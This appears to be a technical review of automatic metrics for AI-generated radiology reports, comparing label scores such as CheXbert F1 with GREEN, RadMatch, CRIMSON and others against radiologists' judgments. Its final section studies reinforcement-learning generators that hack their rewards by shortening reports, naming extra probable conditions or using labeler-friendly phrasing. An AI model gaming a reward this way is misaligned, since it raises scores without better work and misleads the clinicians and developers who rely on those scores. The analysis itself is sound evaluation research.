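The same team tested what happens when a label score is used to decide which reports are acceptable. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that, in this case, gives the doctor a set of generated reports instead of one, with a guarantee that the set contains at least one acceptable report for a chosen share of patients, such as 70%. The guarantee requires a calibration sample of reports already judged acceptable or not. Earlier work had used CheXbert to make these judgments, which avoids the need for radiologists.

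The team first required a generated report to match the reference on every CheXbert label, but too few reports did. It then accepted any report with an F1 of at least 0.4, calibrated two methods on 196 other studies, and used the radiologists' judgments of the 97 studies to check the promise:

| Target | Method | Reports per set | Studies with an admissible report in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 4.7 to 5.0 | 67% to 68% |
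| 70% | CLM | 9.6 to 9.9 | 75% to 76% |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 2.0 to 2.2 | 53% to 54% |
| 55% | CLM | 8.1 to 10.0 | 67% to 77% |

(The ranges cover two variants of each method.)

SCOPE-Gen's sets fell slightly short of both targets. With 97 studies the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so the shortfall could be due to chance. But coming close to the targets doesn't show that CheXbert scores distinguish good reports from bad ones. One CLM variant returned all ten reports every time and reached only 77%, so for 23% of the patients none of the ten was admissible. For the other patients, a few reports picked at random will often include an admissible one. Comparing SCOPE-Gen's sets with random sets of the same size would show how much the CheXbert threshold contributed.

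The results also depend heavily on the threshold. At an F1 of 0.5, SCOPE-Gen needed 6.4 to 7 reports per set for the 70% target, and CLM couldn't produce a valid set. At 0.6, neither method could. The statistics don't establish which threshold corresponds to a clinically acceptable report. Even when a set contains an acceptable report, the doctor still has to work out which one it is.

### Chest CT

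*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar et al., 2026) ran a similar comparison for CT. Seven generators wrote reports for scans from CT-RATE, and each report received eight scores. Clinical experts then rated 175 of the reports, the 25 from each generator on which the scores disagreed most.

GREEN again agreed most closely with the experts, with a rho of 0.70, followed by F1-RadGraph with 0.53. The word-based scores, including BERTScore, had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. The only score based on disease labels, CRG, had a negative correlation. CRG checks which conditions are present and adjusts its penalties according to how common each condition is.

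The negative result probably exaggerates CRG's weakness. The other scores mostly agreed with one another, so CRG would tend to be the outlier in the cases with the most disagreement. If the experts agreed with the other scores even moderately often, CRG would look much worse on these cases than on ordinary ones. The study also had only two reviewers and didn't test an ordinary F1 over the 18 CT-RATE labels.

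Sharma and colleagues also had a language model rephrase the generated reports without changing their meaning. CRG and GREEN scores changed the least, while F1-RadGraph scores changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on the generator. A label score can therefore be very stable when reports are reworded and still disagree with experts.

### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the CheXbert results side by side, with the signs adjusted so that positive values mean agreement with the radiologists.

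| Test | Reports | Radiologists' judgment | Comparison | CheXbert F1 | CheXbert vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 retrieved | errors relative to the reference | pooled | – | 0.495 (tau) |
| RadEval | 624 from three generators | significant errors relative to the reference | pooled | −0.074 (tau) | – |
| CLARITY | 970 from one generator | admissible, relative to the image | averages per study | −0.126 (rho) | 0.386 (rho) |

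Each row measures something different, so ranking the studies' numbers against each other would be a mistake. The two F1 results do agree in direction, though.

How well the score agrees with radiologists depends heavily on the kind of report. ReXVal's reports range from perfect copies to ones with several errors, so they are easy to rank. Reports from modern generators can be much closer in quality. RadEval's 624 reports contain somewhat more than 450 significant errors, less than one each on average, which leaves many reports tied.

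Agreement with radiologists can also depend on the generator's input. In *Evaluation of GPT-4 for Chest X-ray Impression Generation* (Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues, 2023), four radiologists rated impressions that GPT-4 wrote for 25 cases. The tau between CheXbert vector similarity and the ratings was 0.19 when GPT-4 had only the image, 0.10 when it had only the written findings, and 0.49 when it had both. Some of that variation is surely chance because there were so few cases, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

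Agreement can depend even more on what the radiologists record than on the reports. Bologna and colleagues tested the total number of errors that a language model finds with GREEN's instructions. With GPT-4.1 mini, the total's tau was 0.561 on RadEval's findings sections, where radiologists had also counted errors, and 0.197 on RaTE-Eval, where experts had graded whole paragraphs from 0 to 5. The reports differ too, but a raw count naturally matches another count better than it matches a grade, since a long report can contain more errors and still be better.

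Label scores could still be useful for comparing generators. Developers mostly use F1 to compare averages over thousands of reports, and an average can be right even when single scores are noisy. None of these studies reports whether F1 ranks generators in the same order as radiologists do. But averaging only helps with random errors, so if F1 systematically favors generators that name more conditions, a larger test set will make a wrong ranking look more certain.

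### Running a small check

Testing this agreement can start with existing data. ReXVal's files contain the report texts and each radiologist's counts by category, so anyone with access to MIMIC-CXR can run SRR-BERT or another labeler on the reports in an afternoon. It is best to remove the 26 identical pairs first. The files can also be used to measure how well one radiologist's counts agree with the average of the other five, which is a useful human baseline.

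ReXVal can't show how a score behaves on a new generator's reports, though. For that, an evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Draw 60 studies at random from the test set, including normal ones, and collect the reports from each of three generators.
2. Write down what counts as a significant error, with examples, and whether the radiologists should judge against the image, the reference or both.
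3. Shuffle the reports and hide their source. Have two radiologists count the errors independently, by category.
4. Compute how well the two radiologists agree, then average their counts.
5. Compute the label score for each report, using the same labels and rules as in the main results.
6. Compute tau-b within studies and pooled, for all significant errors and separately for omissions and false findings.
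7. Do the same for BLEU and for the number of conditions that each report names.
8. Get confidence intervals by resampling whole studies, with all three reports of each.

Hiding the source matters because opinions about AI can influence ratings. In Ziegelmayer's study, radiologists gave impressions an average of 18.1 out of 20 points when they believed a person had written them and 13.4 when they believed AI had. The radiologists may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have assumed that the bad impressions came from AI.

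Step 7 includes the simple scores as a baseline for F1. If counting the conditions in a report predicts omissions as well as F1 does, the label score's agreement with radiologists on omissions is little evidence that it recognizes the right conditions.

Each radiologist would need nine hours to get through 180 reports at three minutes per report, the time Gu and colleagues' expert took to label one. Counting errors probably takes longer than labeling. With 60 studies, the margin of error for a within-study tau would be roughly 0.17, judging by the width of GREEN's interval in RadEval. Sixty studies would therefore be enough to distinguish a tau of −0.5 from zero, but not a tau of −0.15.

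To choose between two generators, the evaluator should also compare the average number of errors radiologists found in their reports. Suppose the first generator has an F1 of 0.52 and 0.9 significant errors per report, and the second has 0.48 and 0.6. The second generator is better by the radiologists' counts, and if the difference is larger than its margin of error, those counts should outweigh the label score. Reading the reports where the label score and the radiologists' counts disagree most will often show why they differ. For example, the first generator may add a doubtful atelectasis to every report.

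## What disease labels leave out, and which measures supply it

Two reports can have identical labels and still lead to different treatment. Suppose a radiologist wrote the first of these reports and an AI system wrote the second:

- Reference: "Large left pleural effusion, increased since the previous study. 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe. Free gas under the right side of the diaphragm. No pneumothorax."
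- Generated: "Small right pleural effusion, unchanged. 2 cm nodule in the right upper lobe. No pneumothorax."

A labeler that makes no mistakes would give both reports the same CheXpert labels, with Pleural Effusion and Lung Lesion present and Pneumothorax absent. F1 is therefore 1, but the generated report has five errors:

| Content | Reference | Generated | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
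| Side | left effusion | right effusion | a doctor prepares to drain the wrong side |
| Severity | large | small | nobody drains the effusion |
| Change | increased | unchanged | a worsening illness goes unnoticed |
| Size | 9 mm nodule | 2 cm nodule | the patient has unnecessary tests for cancer |
| Condition outside the label set | free gas | not mentioned | a perforated bowel goes untreated |

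SRR-BERT has a label for free gas, so its longer list would reveal that omission, but probably none of the other errors.

### Every label counts the same

Suppose the patient also had a tension pneumothorax and a well-placed central line, so that the reference had four positive labels. A generated report that omitted only the pneumothorax, which is an emergency, would have the same F1 (0.86) as one that omitted only the line, which needs no action.

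An evaluator could weight the labels by urgency. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives a weight of 1 to urgent findings, 0.5 to findings that change treatment but can wait, 0.25 to findings only worth recording, and 0 to harmless changes that are normal at the patient's age. If the labels had these weights, a report that omitted the pneumothorax would have an F1 of 0.71, and one that omitted the line would have an F1 of 0.94.

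The same disease label can cover findings that differ in urgency. "Pneumothorax" includes both tension pneumothorax, which is an emergency, and a tiny pneumothorax that only needs watching. Urgency can also depend on the patient. Baharoon and colleagues treat a calcified aorta as expected in a 75-year-old but as a reason for action in a 25-year-old.

### An experiment with one change per report

Li and colleagues measured how much such errors affect existing scores. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect in each new version, such as a location or a negation. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs of original and rewritten reports. The change is clinically significant in 200 pairs, such as when a 3 cm mass becomes an 8 cm one, and harmless in the other 200, such as when a breathing tube ends within 0.9 cm of the carina (where the windpipe divides)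 instead of within 1 cm.

A useful score would be low for the significant changes and high for the harmless ones. The table shows average scores out of 100 for CheXbert, F1-RadGraph, GREEN and RaTEScore, which matches medical terms by meaning.

| Change | CheXbert | F1-RadGraph | RaTEScore | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 99.9 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 66.6 |
| Wrong change over time | 96.7 | 85.7 | 89.5 | 67.9 |
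| Wrong severity | 95.4 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 74.0 |
| Size or distance | 94.4 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Negation | 69.2 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 80.6 |
| Uncertainty | 60.3 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 83.8 |
| All significant changes | 87.7 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 74.3 |
| All harmless changes | 90.4 | 58.6 | 76.4 | 74.8 |

A CheXbert label records a condition's status, such as present, absent or uncertain, which explains the results in the CheXbert column. Moving an effusion from left to right, or calling a mildly enlarged heart severely enlarged, does not change the label because the condition is still present. Changing "no evidence of pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax is present" changes the label from absent to present, and changing a possible pneumonia to a definite one changes it from uncertain to present.

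How much the score drops for an error in uncertainty depends on the scoring rule. Li and colleagues kept all four statuses separate. The RadEval toolkit counts uncertain as present, so the change from possible to definite pneumonia wouldn't affect F1-CheXbert.

Li and colleagues call the CheXbert score an F1 over exact label matches, but the numbers don't quite fit. The table has only ten pairs for each type of change, so if one label differed in one pair, the average could be at most about 99.6. The unrounded figure for wrong locations is 99.89. The numbers may come from CheXbert vector similarity, which can fall just short of 100. The explanation above would still mostly hold, because CheXbert's training rewards only the correct statuses.

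The last two rows are also hard to compare because the two groups of pairs contain different amounts of text. Li and colleagues kept much of the surrounding report for significant changes, but for harmless ones they often kept only the altered part, so that overall similarity wouldn't raise the score. Extra shared text raises almost any score, so this design favors the reports with significant errors. Comparing types of change within the significant group is safer.

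*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused the 400 pairs and chose, for each score, the cutoff that best separated significant from harmless changes. CheXbert correctly classified 47% of the significant changes and 49% of the harmless ones, which is no better than guessing. BLEU correctly classified only 19% of each. A result so far below 50% suggests that the extra text had a large effect, so CheXbert may be somewhat better at separating the two than its result suggests.

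### Medical terms: F1-RadGraph and RaTEScore

F1-RadGraph uses a program to turn the generated report and the reference report into networks of entities and relations. Entities are terms for body parts and observations, and relations connect them, for example an effusion with its location. The score is an F1 that measures how much the two reports' entities and relations overlap, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of diseases.

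The program might extract "large", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and "increased" from the first sentence of the example reference, and "small", "right", "pleural", "effusion" and "unchanged" from the generated sentence. Two of five entities match, so F1 over the entities is 0.40, and the wrong side and size both lower the score.

But correct paraphrases also lower F1-RadGraph. If the generated report had "extensive fluid in the left pleural cavity, larger than before", it might yield six entities, of which only "left" and "pleural" match. F1 would be 0.36, slightly less than for the wrong report. In Li and colleagues' test, harmless rewording of a lesion's appearance lowered the score to 25.9.

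RaTEScore reduces this problem by comparing the medical terms it extracts by meaning, so "fluid" can match "effusion". *RadSEM* explains that RaTEScore gives more weight to diagnoses and anatomical details than to other terms. Comparing by meaning can also make opposite statements look alike, because "left effusion" and "right effusion" have closely related meanings. RaTEScore is meant to be sensitive to negation, but it still averaged 91.7 for the significant negation errors. The final score also doesn't show which statements matched, so a low score is hard to trace to a particular mistake.

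### Labels with attributes: CLEAR and S-Score

Another approach keeps the labels and adds the missing details. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label 13 CheXpert conditions (all but No Finding) in both reports. For each condition labeled present in both reports, the model extracts five attributes: whether it is new, how it has changed, its severity, its location, and any recommended follow-up. Each attribute gets its own score.

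For the effusion in the example, CLEAR would mark severity and change as wrong. It would probably mark "first occurrence" as correct, because both reports imply that the effusion was there before. For location, one version of the score measures the words that two phrases share, so the wrong side would still get about 0.67, because "left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" share two of three words. Jiang and colleagues also offer a version in which a language model rates the similarity. CLEAR has no attribute for the nodule's size and no label for the free gas.

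CLEAR checks attributes such as severity only for conditions that the generator found, so a generator that reports only obvious effusions could get a high severity score. Two generators' attribute scores can also be based on different patients.

Extraction quality depends on the model. Radiologists rated GPT-4o's extracted attributes on a scale where 1 means correct and 0.5 means partly correct. Its average scores ranged from 0.78 for severity to 0.94 for recommendations. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, averaged 0.40 for recommendations.

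Jiang and colleagues report correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 between their automatic scores and the radiologists' ratings. These are less impressive than they look, because six pairs of published averages are enough to reproduce the correlation of 0.915, and four pairs are enough for 0.994. The correlations also concern how well a model extracts attributes from a report, not whether CLEAR ranks generated reports as radiologists would.

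The S-Score, from *S-RRG-Bench*, follows a similar idea but requires both reports in a fixed computer-readable format. It is the average of two parts:

S-Score = ½ × (disease score + detail score)

The disease score is the mean of two F1 values, one for conditions the reports state and one for those they rule out. If a disease name matches, the detail score averages scores for probability, severity and location, but it doesn't include change over time.

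If all the disease names match, the S-Score is normally at least 0.5, even when the severity and location are all wrong. The formula for probability subtracts the squared error from 1. Probability is scored from 1 to 3, so confusing the lowest and highest values would give −3 unless the software rescales them. *S-RRG-Bench* reports that the S-Score agrees with GPT-4's ratings better than GREEN does, with a tau of 0.59 against 0.44. But the prompt asked GPT-4 to rate the same two things that the S-Score measures, and the test didn't include radiologists' ratings.

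### A list of errors: GREEN

GREEN doesn't need a list of diseases. A language model compares the two reports, counts the findings that match, and lists errors in ReXVal's six categories. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

For the example, the model might list four significant errors: the wrong side, the wrong severity, the missed increase and the omitted free gas. The nodule's size doesn't fit any of the six categories well. Even with these four errors, the score depends on which findings the model counts as matches. If it counts only "no pneumothorax", the score is 1/5, or 0.20. If it also counts the effusion and the nodule, despite their errors, the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

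GREEN's formula may also explain why it scored significant and harmless changes almost equally in Li and colleagues' test. A text with nine matched findings and one real error scores 0.90, while a short text with one matched finding and one false alarm scores 0.50.

In other evaluations, GREEN has agreed with radiologists better than most other scores, and its explanations help people review the errors. However, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) note in *RadMatch* that these explanations are free text and aren't linked to particular sentences.

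### Finding by finding: RadSEM, RadMatch and CRIMSON

Newer measures split the comparison into smaller steps that a person can check. RadSEM (2026) works in three:

1. A language model rewrites both findings sections as short statements, each with one body part and one finding.
2. The model pairs statements that mean the same or differ only in detail. It may not pair two statements that can't both be true, such as "effusion" and "no effusion".
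3. An ordinary program computes one F1 for abnormal statements and one for normal statements, then combines them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

If two statements agree on the abnormality but share no details such as size or severity, the pair gets partial credit of 0.5.

In the example, the nodules would match with a weight of 0.5, and the left effusion, the right effusion and the free gas would be unmatched. F1 for the abnormal statements is 2 × 0.5 / (2 × 0.5 + 3), or 0.25. The normal statements match perfectly, so the total is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.33. With the effusion on the correct side, the score would be 0.70, provided the model treats "large" and "small" as a difference in detail rather than a contradiction.

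RadSEM removes comparisons with earlier studies in step 1, so it can't penalize "unchanged" where the reference has "increased". The evidence for RadSEM is also narrow. *RadSEM* tests the score on five versions of each of 2,448 reports, ranging from a harmless rewording to a reversal of every statement. The score ranked all five versions correctly for 82% of the reports, compared with 22% for RaTEScore and 5% for GREEN. But the test reversed the same kind of short statement that RadSEM compares, and GPT-5 both helped build the test and ran the score. The test shows that RadSEM responds to reversed findings, but it doesn't show whether radiologists would agree with its scores of real generated reports.

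Corbière and colleagues' RadMatch also extracts and pairs findings, but it includes comparisons and measurements. It grades each pair on ten attributes and assigns every finding one of four urgency levels. It can also take the reason for the scan into account, so "no pulmonary embolism" is critical when the doctor ordered the scan to look for one. The main result is a count of significant errors. Several mistakes about one finding count only once, so the example would probably have three errors, one each for the effusion, the nodule and the free gas.

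RadMatch has stronger support from radiologists, who checked its decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. Corbière and colleagues also built a test set of 300 chest and abdominal CT reports with deliberate errors. Radiologists who reviewed the reports rated only 29% of the errors they found as significant, although the team had intended every inserted error to be significant. Any measure that counts "significant" errors therefore depends on the threshold chosen for significance.

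Most of the 13 CT generators that Corbière and colleagues tested made a larger number of significant errors than there were in a standard normal report written without looking at the scan. A label F1 would not show this, because the normal report scores 0 if the labels don't include No Finding, so almost any generator would beat it.

CRIMSON includes this comparison in its scale, where 0 means no better than a normal template and 1 means no significant errors. Its language model extracts the abnormal findings and applies the urgency weights. Matched findings lose credit for significant mistakes, such as the wrong side or a nodule measurement that is too far off. Suppose the model rates the free gas as urgent and gives the effusion and the nodule a weight of 0.5 each. The example would then score 0.19. A report that omitted only the free gas would score 0.50, and one that omitted only the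 nodule would score 0.75.

In Lu and colleagues' test, CRIMSON correctly classified 75% of significant changes and 80.5% of harmless ones, the best balance among the 11 existing scores. This is better evidence than CRIMSON's perfect result on Baharoon and colleagues' own set of 30 cases, because that set illustrates the principles behind the score. CRIMSON's weakness is that its outputs vary between runs, so Baharoon and colleagues averaged five runs for some of their results. They have also released a smaller version that runs locally.

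Asking a strong language model to find significant errors isn't a reliable substitute. With Lu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5.1 detected 98.5% of the significant changes but accepted 42.5% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better overall, detecting 91.5% of the significant changes and accepting 84% of the harmless ones. When they asked for the differences first and judged their importance in a second step, GPT-5.1 accepted more harmless changes (69.5%) and Claude fewer (51%). Newer models may do better, but evaluators should test the exact model and prompt they plan to use.

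### Why keep the label score

A label score is still useful because it takes little compute and is repeatable. A developer who retests a generator every day with the same version of CheXbert can attribute a change in the score to the generator. If a language model scores the reports instead, some of the change may come from the judge.

Results for individual labels also show which condition was missed. If recall for Pneumothorax falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the developer knows which reports to read, whereas a fall in GREEN from 0.45 to 0.42 could have many causes. Error lists from RadMatch or CRIMSON can provide this information too, but only after someone groups the findings by condition.

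Of the nine scores that Li and colleagues tested, CheXbert also had the lowest averages for significant negation and uncertainty errors. The exact order is uncertain because each error type had ten pairs, but CheXbert's advantage over the other three scores in the table is large. A mistaken "no" is one of the most dangerous errors a report can contain, so a label score can usefully supplement measures that are more sensitive to location and severity.

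### Combinations for different purposes

It is better to publish the measures separately than to average them, because a gain on one can hide a loss on another. These combinations are reasonable starting points:

| Purpose | Measures | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent checks during development | precision and recall for each label, plus GREEN on a fixed sample | label scores track omitted findings fairly well, and GREEN tracks all significant errors better |
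| Choosing between finished generators | results for each label, RadMatch, and radiologists' error counts on a sample | radiologists confirmed most of the errors in the Corbière and colleagues audit |
| Urgent conditions | recall for each urgent label, plus CRIMSON | CheXbert's response to negation errors, and CRIMSON's results in the test by Lu and colleagues |
| Severity and change of common chest conditions | label scores, plus CLEAR's separate attribute scores | radiologists' ratings of the attributes in the study by Jiang and colleagues |
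| Chest CT | F1 over the 18 CT-RATE labels, plus RadMatch | RadMatch agreed with radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other on significant errors in CT reports |
| Comparison with older papers | F1-CheXbert and F1-RadGraph with the original settings | comparability only |

These studies tested the measures separately, and none tested the combinations. An evaluator who has radiologists' error counts for a sample of reports can check whether a second measure adds anything to label F1. One way is to take pairs of generated reports for the same imaging study with equal label F1 and count how often the second measure rates the report with fewer significant errors as better. If that happens only about half the time, the second measure isn't supplying what the labels leave out.

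## Training a report generator to raise its label score

Developers also use label scores to train report generators. Ordinary training teaches a generator to imitate radiologists' wording, much of which has little to do with the diagnosis. Training with a label score can instead reward the generator for reporting the right conditions, however it words them. But the generator may learn anything that raises the score, including habits that don't improve its reports.

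### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, gets a number for it (the reward), and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. A common version for report generators is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, use it with CheXbert. For each training image:

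1. The generator writes eight reports, choosing words partly at random so that the reports differ.
2. CheXbert labels each report and the reference. The F1 between the two sets of labels is the reward.
3. Each report gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the words of reports with a positive advantage more likely and the words of the others less likely.

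Suppose four reports for one image have F1 values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. F1 values of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference can count as much as a large one. If all the reports have the same F1, the generator learns nothing from that image. This happened in 35.5% of the groups of reports when Lu and colleagues used their full training set.

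The generator normally learns from radiologists' reports first. In *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025), GRPO without this stage gave a micro F1 of 0.14 over the 14 CheXbert labels, compared with 0.48 with it. Without the earlier training, the generator often wrote only that there were no findings.

### Why the score stops being an independent test

Developers test the trained generator on new patients, but often score it with the same labeler they used in training. Suppose CheXbert wrongly labels some vague phrase as atelectasis. Whenever the reference has atelectasis, reports with that phrase get a higher reward, so the generator learns to use it. The phrase will raise scores on the test patients in the same way.

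Lu and colleagues use CheXbert to help select the training images, to supply the reward, to determine which words get extra weight in training, and to compute the final F1. That F1 rose from 0.385 to 0.516. Much of the gain may be real, but the F1 alone isn't enough to tell how much.

A higher F1 did not always come with a higher GREEN score. Two versions of the generator both reached an F1 of 0.516, but their GREEN scores were 0.311 and 0.258. EKAGen, an earlier generator trained without reinforcement learning, had an F1 of 0.397, but its GREEN score of 0.282 was higher than the second version's.

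*REVA-PO* used BLEU-4, which measures shared runs of up to four words, as its reward. F1 from the CheXpert rules still rose from 0.474 to 0.506, even though it was not used in the reward or to choose the final model. RadGraph F1 also rose, from 0.220 to 0.246, but this gain is weaker evidence because RadGraph F1 helped to choose the final model.

### Three studies with conflicting results

Lu and colleagues found that F1 works well as a reward on its own, except that the wording moves away from the radiologists':

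| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.441 | 0.386 | 0.385 | 0.094 |
| F1 only | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| F1 and BLEU-2 from the start | 0.481 | 0.615 | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| F1 first, then F1 and BLEU-2 | 0.493 | 0.614 | 0.516 | 0.097 |

Adding BLEU-2 in a second phase restored the BLEU-4 score without lowering F1. The team concludes that mixing the two rewards from the start sacrifices accuracy for style. But the three F1 values are so close that chance could explain their order.

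In *REVA-PO*, by contrast, training consistently collapsed early when the reward was F1 from the CheXpert rules. The paper attributes this to the large variation in F1 within each group of reports sampled for the same image. *REVA-PO* used BLEU-4 instead because it varied less and was usually consistent with F1. For 76% of the sampled reports, the two scores were either both above or both below their group averages.

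That agreement rose to 81% after training, and the share of images for which both scores picked the same best report rose from 62% to 78%. These increases may be partly due to the reports becoming less varied. If all four reports for an image are identical, the scores agree automatically, provided the code breaks ties the same way for both.

Zhang and colleagues combined three rewards and tested what each contributed on IU X-Ray, a small collection from Indiana University. Macro F1 over the 14 CheXbert labels was 5.3% before reinforcement learning. It fell to 3.6% with only RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore as rewards, and rose to 6.1% with CheXbert micro F1 added. Adding a fourth reward, for catching rare conditions, lowered it to 5.5%.

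No Finding alone could account for these low percentages. If a generator scored zero on the other 13 labels, its macro F1 would be 5.3% with an F1 of 0.74 on No Finding, 3.6% with 0.50, and 6.1% with 0.85. The full EditGRPO method shows a similar pattern on this collection, with a micro F1 of 0.51 over 14 labels but only 0.08 over the five-label set, which excludes No Finding. The experiment therefore shows that the label reward raised the label score, but not that the generator got better at detecting disease.

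The studies differ in many ways, though all three used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL model. The table gives the settings of *REVA-PO*'s main experiments.

| | Lu and colleagues | *REVA-PO* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 3 billion | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| Labeler in the reward | CheXbert | CheXpert rules | CheXbert |
| Other rewards | none, or BLEU-2 | none in the F1 test | RadGraph F1, RaTEScore |
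| Training data | about 54,000 MIMIC-CXR samples | 10,000 MIMIC-CXR reports | 2,365 IU X-Ray studies |
| Batch size | 64 | 8 | 32 |
| Division by standard deviation | yes | yes | no |

*REVA-PO* also sampled four reports per image, half as many as Lu and colleagues, and used a learning rate three times as high. Small groups and batches make each update noisier, which may have contributed to the collapse. Even with BLEU-4, training collapsed without either the penalty for drifting from a reference model or the periodic resets of the generator to its best version.

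The variation in F1 can't fully explain the collapse, because *REVA-PO* divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a wide spread doesn't by itself make the updates larger. A more specific problem could be that F1 changes in jumps, and one misread sentence can reverse the order of two similar reports. Dividing by the standard deviation may also do harm. In Zhang and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR experiments, micro F1 was 0.478 with the division and 0.547 without it. Finding the cause would require changing the labeler, group size and batch size one at a time in the same setup.

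### Naming more conditions

F1 can reward a generator for naming conditions that are probably absent. In the pooled formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), naming one more condition adds 1 to the denominator. If the condition is in the reference with probability q, it adds 2q to the numerator on average. F1 therefore tends to rise whenever

q > F1 / 2

A generator with an F1 of 0.5 can raise its expected score by naming any condition that has more than a one-in-four chance of being in the reference report. If uncertain labels count as present, it gets the same credit for writing "possible pneumonia" as for writing "pneumonia".

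There is evidence that generators do name more conditions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, trained a generator with an adjustable balance between CheXbert precision and recall. F1 was highest with 70% of the weight on recall. Their published precision and recall imply these counts for every 100 conditions in the references:

| | Named | Correct | False |
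|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label reward | 73 | 40 | 33 |
| With the label reward | 130 | 66 | 64 |

F1 rose from 0.459 to 0.571, although more than half of the 57 additional conditions were false according to the references. Some of these may have been visible on the images. Accepting more false findings in exchange for higher recall may also be worthwhile for screening, which Chen and colleagues give as a reason to favor recall. But the F1 alone doesn't show that the number of false findings nearly doubled.

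A label reward doesn't always have this effect. When Chen and colleagues used it without comparing groups of reports, precision rose from 0.392 to 0.590 and recall hardly changed.

Giving urgent conditions more weight doesn't remove the incentive to guess. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) adds a condition's weight to the reward when the condition is correctly reported and subtracts the same weight when it is missed or falsely reported. Under this formula, reporting a condition raises the expected reward whenever its probability is above one third. A larger weight makes errors on a pneumothorax count more in training, but it doesn't change that threshold.

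### Dropping details and writing for the labeler

A generator trained only on label F1 isn't penalized for omitting an effusion's size or side, since the labels don't include them. None of these studies directly shows that a label reward causes such omissions. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, BLEU-4 fell from 0.094 to 0.046, which could be due to lost detail or to different wording.

Shorter reports have been a problem with another reward. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained their generator, RadVLM, with four different rewards. The scores below are out of 100.

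| Reward | Mean length in characters | CheXbert micro F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 207 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 |
| GLEU (word overlap) | 209 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

Training with the RadGraph reward cut the reports to less than half their length, and most other scores fell. Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. Even RadGraph F1 rose more with the other three rewards, although the RadGraph reward used a stricter version of that score than the table shows.

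Using BERTScore or GLEU as the reward raised CheXbert F1 almost as much as using RadCliQ, which includes CheXbert vector similarity. Neither BERTScore nor GLEU uses a labeler, so, as in *REVA-PO*, rewarding similarity to the reference text was enough to improve the label score.

Rewards can also fail in other ways. *REVA-PO* gives an example in which a string of repeated keywords scores 0.75 on RadGraph F1 and a readable report scores 0.50. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes degenerate behavior when the reward covered only the location of findings.

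A generator could also learn phrases that the labeler classifies reliably. This is only a possibility so far, but Lu and colleagues' method seems to encourage it by giving extra weight to the words that most affect CheXbert's output. Hiding the top tenth of those words changed the labels about twice as often as hiding random words (32.7% against 16.4%). Standard phrasing may also help doctors, so this isn't necessarily bad, but it becomes a problem if the generator learns phrases that CheXbert mislabels in ways that raise its score.

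### Checking the trained generator

The most useful comparison is between the same generator before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing it with other systems mixes the effect of the reward with differences in models and training data.

A labeler that played no part in training should score the generator's reports from before and after training. If the generator was trained with CheXbert, SRR-BERT is one option, provided the evaluator runs it on single sentences and discards the absent labels. CheXbert is a poor check on a generator trained with the CheXpert rules, because CheXbert learned from the output of those rules. If F1 for pleural effusion rises by 0.10 with the training labeler and 0.09 with the second labeler, the gain is probably not specific to one labeler. If it rises by only 0.01 with the second labeler, someone should read the reports that account for the difference.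 The evaluator should choose the second labeler in advance and not use it to pick the final model.

Scoring the reports with a second labeler won't reveal every problem, since guessing more conditions can raise F1 with both labelers. Average report length and the frequency of each label are therefore worth tracking throughout training. If atelectasis is in 20% of the reference reports and goes from 15% to 35% of the generated ones, the generator is probably overcalling it. Counting mentions of side, size and change can reveal whether the generated reports are losing those details.

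A length penalty in the reward may not be enough to keep reports from getting shorter. *DobicVLM* (2026) penalizes lengths outside 80 to 450, but length makes up only 5% of the total reward. A report half the minimum length would lose less than 2% of the maximum reward.

GREEN can serve as an additional check, though Gundersen and colleagues warn that it can favor longer reports. It is also no longer an independent check if developers use it as a reward.

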